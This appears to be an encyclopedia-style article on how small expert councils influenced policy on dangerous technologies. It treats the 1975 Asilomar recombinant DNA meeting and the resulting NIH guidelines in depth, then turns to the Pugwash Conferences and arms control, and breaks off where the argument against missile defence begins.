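# Expert councils and dangerous technologies: when small groups of scientists and notables changed state policy

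## Kinds of expert council and how their influence is judged

An expert council is a small, selected group of people with scientific or public standing that meets to advise on a technology or set limits on it, whether or not a state convened it. Since 1945 such groups have taken up nuclear weapons, biological weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms), research on human embryos and, since 2017, artificial intelligence. Some had a budget, a staff and a mandate from a legislature, while others met for only a few days at a conference centre. Hardly any could make law, so their effect on policy depended on adoption, when a state body turns a recommendation into a funding rule, a regulation, a statute, a treaty or a negotiating position.

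### Five kinds of council

What a council can achieve depends largely on who convenes it. Scientists who call a meeting themselves can agree to limit their own work, sometimes through a moratorium (a temporary halt to a line of work), and can draft rules for their field. However, they cannot bind a laboratory that does not take part unless a funder or a government adopts the rules. The usual example is the 1975 meeting of biologists on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, California.

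Unofficial dialogue between people from rival states is called Track II diplomacy, or Track 1.5 when officials also attend. Participants return home with new arguments and contacts. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together starting in 1957.

An official advisory commission advises a government that has asked for its report. Britain's Warnock committee on embryo research (1982–1984) published its advice, while the scientists who advised American presidents on weapons mostly gave theirs in confidence. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, complain that appointed advisers often lack the authority to answer questions they haven't been asked, but this depends on the statute. The US President's Commission on bioethics (1980–1983) could add topics to its list, and Gray (1995),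 in *Bioethics Commissions*, judged that the commission's most successful report, on forgoing life-sustaining treatment, was one it had undertaken on its own initiative.

Summits bring together the governments and companies that would have to act. They can produce declarations and voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England did in 2023. Finally, assessment panels summarise the evidence for governments without prescribing policy. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition came out in 2025, is the work of such a panel. Gottstein and Matz would like most scientific advice to work roughly this way, with advisers setting out the options and their risks, costs and benefits, and politicians choosing among them.

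The boundaries between these kinds are loose. For instance, governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the assessment panel. The table lists the main cases with the kind that fits each best. Its last column lists what happened afterwards, which is not by itself evidence that the council caused it.

| Date | Council or process | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal group on international control of atomic energy | Official commission | The United States put a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations; the Soviet Union rejected it |
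| 1949 | General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb | Official commission, confidential | President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in 1950 |
| 1957–1972 | Pugwash Conferences | Unofficial dialogue | Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) |
| 1969 | Scientists advising President Nixon on biological weapons | Official advice, confidential | Nixon renounced the weapons that November |
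| 1975 | Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA | Scientists' own meeting | The US National Institutes of Health issued research guidelines in 1976 |
| 1975–1978 | US National Commission on research with human subjects | Official commission | The US health department wrote some of its recommendations into regulations |
| 1982–1984 | Warnock committee | Official commission | Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990 |
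| 2015 onward | Biologists' meetings on gene editing and, later, mirror life | Scientists' own meetings | No treaty on either subject |
| 2017 | Asilomar conference on AI | Scientists' own meeting | California's legislature endorsed its principles in a 2018 resolution |
| 2023 onward | International Dialogues on AI Safety, with Chinese and Western scientists | Unofficial dialogue | Participants signed joint statements |
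| 2023–2026 | AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi | Summit | Governments signed declarations; companies made voluntary commitments |
| 2024–2026 | *International AI Safety Report* | Assessment panel | Governments received the assessments, with no duty to act on them |

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy and private companies build much of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It concludes that such comparisons can still be useful, partly because a difference may explain why a method that worked in one field is unlikely to work in another.

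### Epistemic communities

The best-known theory of why governments listen to experts comes from international relations. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members share principled beliefs about what is worth pursuing, causal beliefs about what leads to what, criteria for deciding which claims are valid, and a policy project.

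Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, but a subgroup working on a concrete programme, such as the Keynesians, may form one. Haas offers a test for distinguishing an epistemic community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on.

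An expert council is a body that meets, while an epistemic community is a network to which the council's members may or may not belong. The US National Commission illustrates the difference. According to Gray, its members were deeply divided over the morality of abortion, so they probably lacked the shared principled beliefs that an epistemic community has by definition, yet some of their recommendations became part of federal regulations. The theory of epistemic communities therefore fits some councils better than others.

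Haas's causal argument has three stages: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. A government faces a problem whose consequences it cannot estimate, often after a crisis or a failed policy. Its leaders may not know which outcome would serve their own interests, so they turn to specialists. The specialists explain the causes and likely effects, which rules out some options before anyone has formally chosen. If members of the community then take posts in ministries and regulatory agencies, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in. On this theory, experts should matter most when an issue is new and technical and leaders have no settled view of it.

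Nuclear strategy fits that description well, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that leaders' expectations about such a war had to rest on abstract models, which a community of American arms control specialists supplied. The US government selected the specialists' ideas as the basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles embodied them. Adler also found that the community consisted of several factions that agreed on enough to unite against their rivals. This finding is in slight tension with a later hypothesis by Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, that more cohesive communities have more influence on policy.

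Cross also gathered the conditions for success proposed in two decades of studies. Experts persuade more easily when they can reach all the top decision-makers, when they arrive early enough to shape the terms of the debate, when their competitors are divided or unsure of their aims, and when respected numerical data exist. It also helps if the subject is a natural system rather than a social one, and if the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of the institutions they are addressing.

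Accepting that last condition comes close to accepting the main objection to the theory, which is that states adopt only the advice that already suits them. Haas acknowledged the view that leaders may defer to technical advice only when it lets them pursue goals they already had or widen their political coalition. Gottstein and Matz, a physicist and a lawyer, likewise write that most politicians prefer to follow their own plans and listen to scientists only when the advice fits those plans.

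*The Purposes of Arms Control (2018)* argues that states often use negotiations to advance competitive agendas in the name of peace. Cameron (2025) reads the 1991 START I treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, as the triumph of the American idea of strategic stability over the Soviet one rather than a reconciliation of the two. If Cameron is right, an idea can end up in a treaty because the stronger party held it, regardless of how many expert seminars preceded the treaty.

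Haas replied that leaders who do not know their interests cannot simply pick the advice that serves them, and that authority they delegate in a crisis may stay delegated afterwards. He added that experts whom a government calls in to lend a decision credibility sometimes push it towards goals the government had not intended. He did not claim that power stops mattering, and he noted that earlier research had found that scientists had only slight and temporary influence on American policymaking.

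Events around 1945 give both sides some support. Hatz, summarising work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, writes that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, a proposal that would normally have looked naive or extreme. The shock of the bomb opened the debate, much as Haas's theory would predict. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which it apparently saw as a way to cement American nuclear dominance.

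The two views are easiest to tell apart when leaders firmly oppose what the experts recommend and then change course. If the leaders already wanted the policy, its adoption is consistent with both views.

### Attention, adoption and counterfactual influence

People who say that a council "had influence" may mean that others discussed its work, that a state body adopted its recommendations, or that the state acted differently than it would have without the council (counterfactual influence).

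Attention is the easiest to measure but can mislead badly. In 1993, Gray searched legal and medical databases for citations to the reports of the President's Commission. A 1981 report, *Protecting Human Subjects*, had 37 citations in the *Federal Register*, where the US government publishes its regulations, but only two in medical journals and none in law reviews. Nearly all of its regulatory influence came from one uncontroversial recommendation, that federal agencies should share a single set of rules. The report on forgoing life-sustaining treatment showed the opposite pattern, with 71 citations in law reviews, 36 in court cases and five in the *Register*. A third report, *Defining Death*, does not appear in the *Register* count at all because it mainly affected state laws, so a search limited to federal regulations would miss its adoption.

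A council's apparent influence also depends on when it is judged. Gray mentions an American commission on the cost of medical care from around 1930. Its proposals failed in the legislature, but health policy specialists were still discussing its report sixty years later.

The gap between adoption and counterfactual influence is easiest to see with numbers. The following example is invented. A government is thinking of banning a type of experiment, and without outside advice its leaders are 60% likely to do so. A council recommends the ban, which raises the likelihood to 85%, and the ban goes through. Every newspaper can truthfully report that the government followed the council's advice. The council's contribution is the difference between the two likelihoods:

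85% − 60% = 25 percentage points.

Suppose also that the council could only push leaders towards the ban. The chance that this ban depended on the council is then 25 out of 85, or about 29%, so it would probably have happened anyway.

The same arithmetic can show that a council had influence even when it seems to have failed. A council that raised the likelihood of a ban from 5% to 30% would also have contributed 25 percentage points, yet seven times out of ten there would be no ban and the government would appear to have ignored its experts. A council may also change the date or wording of a policy without affecting whether it is adopted, in which case the comparison has to be between dates or wordings.

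Researchers cannot observe the 60%, so they have to estimate it. Haas set out a procedure for this that he called straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the members of the expert group, establishes what they believed from early publications, testimony and interviews, and traces their contacts with decision-makers over time. The researcher then has the harder task of finding credible alternatives that the group's influence closed off and testing other explanations for what the leaders did. Haas also asked researchers to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and to compare the periods before, during and after their activity. A claim of influence that passes these tests is still a judgement about probabilities, but other people can check it.

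### Three problems of evidence

Much of the advice that might have mattered was secret. Pugwash participants met privately, as individuals, so that they could speak more candidly than official talks usually allowed, but this privacy also left fewer records. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes a general shortage of documents on the Soviet side. Historians cannot tell from a missing memorandum whether a scientist spoke to a minister, so accounts of influence inside closed governments often have to rely on who knew whom and when.

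Participants also write much of the history. Gottstein and Matz, drawing on a description that the Pugwash central office issued in 1995, credit the conferences with a useful background role in five treaties between 1963 and 1993. Participants' testimony is indispensable because they are often the only witnesses, but they have reasons to remember the meetings as important. Gray discloses that he served on the staff of one of the two commissions he studied and was a long-term consultant to the other. In his survey of former participants, only five of the 18 former members of the President's Commission whom he approached returned the questionnaire, compared with nine of 12 former staff, so the results reflect the staff's view more heavily.

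The choice of cases is another problem, because researchers tend to study famous councils, and councils tend to be famous because something happened after they met. Cross criticises the literature on epistemic communities for relying on single case studies, and reports that one of its more sceptical contributors, Anthony Zito, deliberately picked an easy test. A celebrated success can show how influence works and how large it can be, but it shows almost nothing about how often councils succeed, because estimating that rate requires counting the forgotten councils too. Gray partly avoided this problem. He began with two commissions that people generally cite as successes, but compared their twenty main reports, including three that "sank like a rock", in a former staff member's phrase, and appeared to have been ignored completely.

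### Three grounds of legitimacy

A council's legitimacy, meaning here the acceptability of its authority, is a separate question from whether it changed policy. People judge legitimacy on three grounds, which political scientists often call input, throughput and output.

Participation concerns which disciplines, countries and interests are represented, who chose the members, and whether the people who will live with the decision had a say. Procedure concerns how the body works, including how open it is and how it handles conflicts of interest and dissent. Gottstein and Matz put transparency first among their principles for expert advice and want it to cover the choice of advisers, the way a government obtains advice, the recommendations and the politicians' response. They would also use regulations to keep legislators and people with close ties to industry off advisory commissions.

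Judging a council by its results means asking whether its decisions reduce the danger, what burdens they impose, and on whom. A council can do well on one ground and badly on another, since open hearings don't guarantee a useful rule and a closed committee can still produce one. Judging results also requires the counterfactual test, because a council deserves credit only for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it.

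## The 1975 Asilomar meeting and the research rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and recommended safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Sixteen months later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that supports medical research, made a stricter version of those rules a condition of its funding. Both sets of rules and an official account of how NIH drafted its own survive, so historians can trace the scientists' influence more closely in this case than in most others.

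### From one experiment to a moratorium

The concern began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing in 1971. He planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to find out whether the virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz discussed the plan that June at a workshop on Long Island, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack did not want anyone to combine it with a virus that could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Donald Fredrickson, who was NIH's director when it issued the rules, told the story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

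Millions of people had already received SV40 in the mid-1950s because it had contaminated early polio vaccines. Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at NIH, noted in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that there was still no sign that it had harmed them. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium. According to Grace's case study of the meeting, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Berg's group built the joined molecule in 1972 but decided not to put it into *E. coli* after Berg consulted colleagues.

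A year later the technique became much easier. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Stanley Cohen of Stanford described how he, Annie Chang, Herbert Boyer and Robert Helling had joined pieces of two plasmids, which are small DNA molecules that bacteria carry outside their chromosomes. When they put the result into *E. coli*, it copied itself and the genes from both plasmids worked. Boyer presented the method at the 1973 Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. The scientists there saw that it would let them combine DNA from almost any two organisms, and voted to send an open letter to the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine. In the letter, which appeared in *Science*, they asked the Academy to set up a study committee.

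The Academy appointed a committee under Berg, and in July 1974 its members published a second letter in *Science*. They asked scientists worldwide to join them in postponing certain experiments until someone had better assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked researchers to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They wanted the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose own method had prompted the alarm, and James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA. Some scientists disagreed with the moratorium, but Grace found that everyone observed it.

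NIH set up the advisory committee on 7 October 1974, four months before the Asilomar meeting. The committee's official duties repeated the letter almost word for word, including the aim of developing procedures to "minimize the spread of such molecules within human and other populations". Both texts appear in NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). The shared wording is unusually direct evidence of influence, because a government body copied its task from a letter that a group of scientists had published three months earlier.

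### The meeting and its statement

The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the Asilomar meeting, and NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for it. By NIH's count, the participants included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 representatives of the press and four lawyers. They reviewed the science and the hazards, and at the end voted on a draft statement by the organisers. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

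The organisers, Berg, Baltimore, Brenner and colleagues (1975), published the agreed conclusions as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They wrote that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. This ended the moratorium except for three kinds of experiment that they said scientists should not yet attempt: those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres in which the bacteria could make harmful products.

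The organisers called their risk rankings interim assignments, which researchers should revise upward or downward with experience. They wrote that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder their survival. They added that molecular biologists did not usually study such questions and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology. Fredrickson was blunter, writing that many molecular biologists of the time had received only rudimentary instruction in handling pathogens.

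The statement had no legal force. It urged individual scientists to follow its proposals until national bodies had written their own codes of practice.

### How the rules matched containment to risk

Under the agreement, scientists could do nearly any experiment, but they had to use stronger containment for experiments with greater estimated risk. The requirements could change as knowledge improved, without anyone having to renegotiate that principle.

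Physical containment, one of two kinds of barrier, means laboratory equipment and procedures that keep organisms from escaping. The 1975 statement described four levels, from minimal to high risk, and the 1976 guidelines had four similar ones, called P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary one in which people followed standard practice for handling microbes. P2 added restrictions on access and a ban on the then-common practice of sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. P3 required safety cabinets and air pressure lower than in the rest of the building, so that air flowed inward. A P4 laboratory was an isolated facility with airlocks, where workers changed their clothes and showered before leaving.

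Biological containment means choosing host bacteria and gene-carrying DNA molecules that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Participants at Asilomar realised that they could deliberately weaken the organisms, for example by breeding bacteria that need nutrients they would not find in nature. NIH defined three levels of biological containment for K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK1 was the ordinary strain with suitable carriers. For EK2, scientists had to modify the host or the carrier so that no more than one in 100 million of the inserted genes would survive in natural conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

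Singer mentions accidents in which a worker might swallow a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 bacteria of an EK2 strain escaped, the expected number of survivors carrying the foreign gene would be at most

1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 0.00001,

or one survivor in every 100,000 such accidents. A dense ten-litre culture might hold about ten trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped, the same survival rate would leave about 100,000 survivors, which helps explain why the scientists worried about large volumes.

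For example, suppose a biologist in 1976 wanted to study chicken genes. She would cut up all of a chicken's DNA with enzymes, join the fragments to plasmids and put them into *E. coli*. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment because the mixture contained every gene the animal had, including any that might be harmful. The 1975 statement called for a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host for DNA from warm-blooded animals, since it was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The 1976 guidelines required P3 and EK2 for the chicken experiment.

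The biologist could then qualify for lighter requirements. If she purified the gene she wanted to 99% before joining it to the plasmid, and showed that the sample contained no harmful genes, she could lower either the P level or the EK level by one, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. If she had already done the shotgun experiment and picked out a single line of bacteria carrying a well-understood, harmless gene, she could ask NIH to let her continue at P2 with EK1. A different source of DNA would have changed the starting requirements, as the table shows.

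| Source of the mixed DNA fragments put into *E. coli* | 1975 statement | 1976 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Frog that makes no potent toxin | Low-risk laboratory, safest host available | P2 with EK2 |
| Chicken | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened host | P3 with EK2 |
| Monkey | Moderate-risk laboratory, weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Highly dangerous pathogen | Postpone | Prohibited |

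The requirements for monkey DNA were stricter in practice than they looked. By January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems but no EK3 system, so shotgun experiments with DNA from an adult monkey required a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

### How the recommendations became NIH rules

The NIH advisory committee held its first meeting in San Francisco immediately after the Asilomar conference. It proposed that NIH use the Asilomar recommendations as temporary rules, and NIH agreed. A subcommittee under David Hogness, a biochemist who had signed the 1974 letter, then drafted detailed guidelines, which the full committee revised at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Many scientists wrote to criticise the revised draft, most of them because they found it too lax. A second subcommittee, under the biologist Elizabeth Kutter, then wrote a stricter version. In December the committee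 compared all three drafts and voted on them item by item.

Fredrickson took the proposal to a public meeting in February 1976, where he also sought advice from people outside the field. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, an annotated version of the draft, records some of the arguments about it. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer objected that organisms would escape and nobody could recall them, whereas a government could stop production of a chemical such as DDT. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer, thought physical containment depended too much on fallible people and only biological containment could protect the public from a real risk. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, found the guidelines appropriate and wanted NIH to issue them as quickly as possible.

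Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. For instance, the Asilomar statement would have let scientists make established human pathogens resistant to more antibiotics in a moderate- or high-risk laboratory. NIH prohibited transferring drug resistance to microbes not known to acquire it naturally, if this could make a drug less useful against disease. It also prohibited the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA. The government kept the scientists' structure for the rules but changed many of the details, usually to make them more cautious.

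NIH adopted the guidelines quickly, mainly because it could bind researchers by changing the terms of its grants, without waiting for Congress. Most molecular biologists worked in the United States, and NIH was a major source of their funding. Each applicant had to estimate the hazards of the proposed work and describe the containment, a committee at the applicant's institution had to certify the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the assessment along with the scientific merit. NIH staff could not award a grant for recombinant DNA research that had not gone through this process. Fredrickson issued the guidelines before NIH had finished the environmental review that federal law normally required, arguing that delay would make an accident more likely.

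The recommendations were also specific enough to turn into rules. An official can check whether a laboratory has a safety cabinet or whether a bacterial strain has passed a test, but cannot easily enforce a promise to be careful.

Few companies had any reason to resist. At the time of Asilomar, the technique had not yet been put to practical use, as the organisers noted in their statement. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first companies to use it, until 1976.

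The guidelines came quickly, but their reach was narrow. The first version bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, and the guidelines never had the force of a law passed by Congress. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the same rules to their grantees, and a committee of federal agencies later secured wider agreement. The rules still did not bind companies that used their own money. Singer expected them to comply voluntarily on a large scale, but NIH had no grant to withhold if they did not.

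The copied wording is strong evidence that the Academy committee's letter led NIH to create its advisory committee. The evidence that the conference itself changed policy is weaker, since the advisory committee already existed and its job was to write guidelines. Without Asilomar, it would probably have written some anyway, but it would have started without an agreed scale of risks or a supporting vote by scientists in the field.

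Britain offers a partial comparison. A British working party reported on the subject in January 1975, a month before the conference, and a second published guidelines in June 1976. Singer judged the British and American rules similar, although the British did not prohibit any experiment outright. However, British scientists had read the 1974 letter and attended the conference, so the British case doesn't show what a government would have done on its own.

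### The bills in Congress

Time's *Doomsday*, an article from the spring of 1977, reports that the Asilomar conference alarmed the public, although the scientists there thought they had reassured people. Newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA began to print frightening headlines, and two months after the conference Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on the subject. Kennedy complained that the participants "were making public policy" in private.

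*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) gives the fullest account of what Congress did next. In late 1975 Kennedy and two Republican senators introduced a bill to create a commission that would study recombinant DNA and other scientific advances. It passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House. Bills came faster after NIH published its guidelines, and by the end of 1978 members of the two chambers had proposed 14 different bills, all sponsored by Democrats.

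Some of these bills would only have set up commissions. Others would have required licences for all recombinant DNA research, including research at companies, which the existing rules did not bind. The proposed fines ranged from $1,000 to $50,000, and several bills included prison terms. Kennedy's main bill, S. 1217 of 1977, would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the commission's eleven members would not have been biologists.

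At first many researchers wanted a federal law, and Fields found that in the spring they had urged Congress to set uniform rules for universities and industry. They feared that states and towns, which had begun to act on their own, would impose something worse. Maryland and New York passed laws on the research, as did six municipalities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. A national law could have replaced this patchwork only if it overrode local rules.

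Scientists turned against the legislation when they saw its terms. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that Kennedy's bill was moving towards enactment just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm were concluding from new findings that they could do the research in complete safety. They were now working hard to block the strictest provisions, and worried that the federal law would let states and towns impose tighter limits or ban the work. Opponents of the bills argued that a costly new bureaucracy would make sense only if the research posed a substantial threat, and that nobody had found one.

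Universities lobbied too. In 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, Harvard supported a House bill by Representative Paul Rogers that had strong language on federal standards, but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened that language. Another congressman, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff said the Harvard draft had procedural errors, and Rogers developed an alternative bill. The *Crimson* also reported that some professors who believed the public had a right to check the research stayed silent while administrators lobbied to override local rules.

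None of the 14 bills became law. Spivak and colleagues suggest that the ethical concerns may not have been strong enough, that members of Congress may not have understood the science, or that its benefits had become too obvious. Genentech announced in September 1978 that bacteria had produced human insulin. Until then, insulin for patients had come from animals.

It is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because most bills in Congress fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them. In the spring of 1977, Time described federal legislation as impending and likely to cover industrial laboratories, and Sullivan also thought a law was coming. The prospects for a law therefore worsened over the following year and a half. Lobbying and new safety evidence both fit that timing, and they reinforced each other, because the most persuasive witnesses for the safety of the research were scientists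 who had once called for a halt. The dispute over local rules probably mattered too, because it divided people who agreed that there should be national standards.

### Whether Asilomar prevented legislation

Scientists sometimes credit Asilomar with sparing their field a restrictive law, and Grace lists the avoidance of regulation among the conference's possible consequences. The claim has some merit. By 1977 NIH had working rules, a committee to revise them and a way to enforce them on its grantees, so senators could let a bill die without leaving the research unregulated. Without those rules, inaction would have been harder to defend.

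But the order of events counts against the stronger version of the claim. Congress became interested after the conference, and Spivak and colleagues think the guidelines probably caused the later rise in attention, because they showed that the technology had become practical. The guidelines also made legislation easier to write, because members of Congress could adopt NIH's safety standards unchanged and argue only about whom to bind and who should enforce them. The claim is false below the federal level, where two states and several towns legislated.

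The evidence supports the claim that the rules that grew out of Asilomar made it easier for Congress to drop the subject of recombinant DNA once the scientists had changed their minds about the danger. Nobody can say what Congress would have done without the 1974 letter and the conference. It might have paid no attention until much later, or it might have reacted to an accident or to a critic such as Pollack going to the press.

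### Three readings of Asilomar

Admirers treat Asilomar as a model of scientific responsibility. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, stopped some of their own experiments and invited journalists to watch them decide what to do. They also accepted rules that became stricter than the ones they had proposed. The moratorium is the best evidence for this view, because it delayed the participants' work in a competitive field and everyone complied. The precautions also brought a lasting improvement in the physical safety of laboratories, which Berg later named as one of the most important results. That improvement would have been worthwhile even if recombinant DNA had never been a special hazard.

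A second view is that the alarm was needless. Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter, and Cohen and Boyer also came to criticise the process. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that bacteria carrying foreign genes would be at a disadvantage in nature and would die out. NIH used similar reasoning in 1976. It calculated that a new organism growing 10% more slowly than its natural competitor would fall from 90% of a population to one part in a million in about 200 generations, or little more than a week. In 1983, after a decade of recombinant DNA experiments, the NIH official Bernard Talbot still described the risks as hypothetical. By then NIH had loosened the guidelines.

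These facts show that the danger was smaller than many people had feared. Whether the precautions were a mistake depends on what people could have known in 1975, when the relevant tests had hardly begun. A decade without accidents under containment doesn't prove that containment was unnecessary, though the continued lack of harm after NIH relaxed the rules is better evidence. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who commented on the draft guidelines, argued that scientists had no moral obligation to do the research but did have an obligation to avoid harm, so the benefit of the doubt should go to the worriers. Someone who accepts that argument can think the pause was right even though the alarm was mistaken, but people who give more weight to the medical benefits of faster research will judge the pause more harshly.

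On the least flattering interpretation, scientists used Asilomar to keep control of their field. Kennedy's complaint about private policymaking supports this view, as does the organisers' decision to leave genetic engineering of humans and biological weapons off the agenda. Critics could also cite an objection from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute that Callahan had co-founded, that the four months between the public meeting of February 1976 and the final guidelines were too short for proper public input. Fredrickson, who was not a critic, thought that biologists' belief in their right to regulate themselves was central to the whole controversy.

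This charge is not very convincing as an account of motives in 1974 and 1975. The signatories of the letter asked a government agency to supervise them, and publishing their worries attracted the attention that people trying to keep control would want to avoid. Fredrickson found it ironic that the scientists' voluntary restraint had endangered the freedom they depended on. The charge fits 1977 and 1978 better, when researchers and universities campaigned against a licensing commission with a majority of non-biologists and tried to take away towns' power to set stricter rules. Even then, many of them sincerely believed the research was safe, so the campaign does not show that the earlier caution was a pretence.

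## Pugwash and the arms control treaties of 1963 and 1972

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, physicists who wanted to limit nuclear weapons could not rely on a funding agency to turn their recommendations into rules, because the weapons belonged to rival governments. From 1957 some of them tried to reach both sides through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings of scientists from the Soviet Union, the United States, their allies and some non-aligned countries. Supporters credit the conferences with a part in several treaties. The strongest case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the two superpowers agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles.

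### How the conferences worked

On 9 July 1955 in London, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The Russell–Einstein manifesto, most of whose signatories were Nobel laureates, warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered humanity and called on scientists to meet to discuss how to avert nuclear war. Russell and his allies planned a conference in New Delhi but cancelled it because of the Suez crisis of 1956. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, who paid for 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, to meet in July 1957 at Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he had a house.

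Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how a small committee built an organisation on that first meeting. The committee held conferences once or twice a year and chose the participants, often on a colleague's recommendation. Nobody could later attribute a remark to its speaker. The organisers kept small rooms free for unplanned conversations and arranged picnics and concerts where people could also talk. They also looked for Western scientists with government connections, who could pass on ideas quietly at home. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

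Money was short, especially after the scientists cut their ties with Eaton, whose open friendliness towards Moscow had become a liability. The American Pugwash group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, but in most years it had about half that. In 1964 its income was $21,000. These figures come from a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported and lists in its *History of Philanthropy* (2022).

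The meetings were much less private for the Soviet participants than for the Western ones. The Soviet government chose scientists it considered politically reliable, and officials briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. The government hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy, and the Western organisers knew this. But the supervision also meant that what the Soviet scientists heard could reach their government.

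Kraft and Sachse connect this to the "paradox of state strength", a term from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. Western scientists were free to criticise their governments, but many officials distrusted them and they had to compete with other groups for attention. Soviet scientists had little freedom to dissent, but the most senior belonged to the political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin.

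Some of the most important conversations took place in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller group that grew out of Pugwash. People often call it the Doty group after its American chairman, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide, *RG XXI-B*, Americans began organising the project in 1961, and the Ford Foundation began funding it in 1963. The first US–Soviet meeting took place off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, and the project ran until 1975. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalled travelling to Moscow with the group, which met at the Soviet Academy's headquarters.

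A record of one of its meetings, on 28–30 December 1967, survives at the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. The participants discussed strategic weapons, the planned non-proliferation treaty and the Vietnam War. The Americans included Henry Kissinger, whom the archive lists as a Harvard professor and White House consultant at the time. Thirteen months later he became President Nixon's national security adviser. The Soviet side included Aleksandr Shchukin, who later joined the Soviet delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty.

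### The argument against missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor that destroys an incoming warhead. In the late 1950s and 1960s, many American arms control specialists came to think that such a weapon could make nuclear war more likely, even though it seems as if it could only save lives. The reasons are easiest to see with invented numbers.

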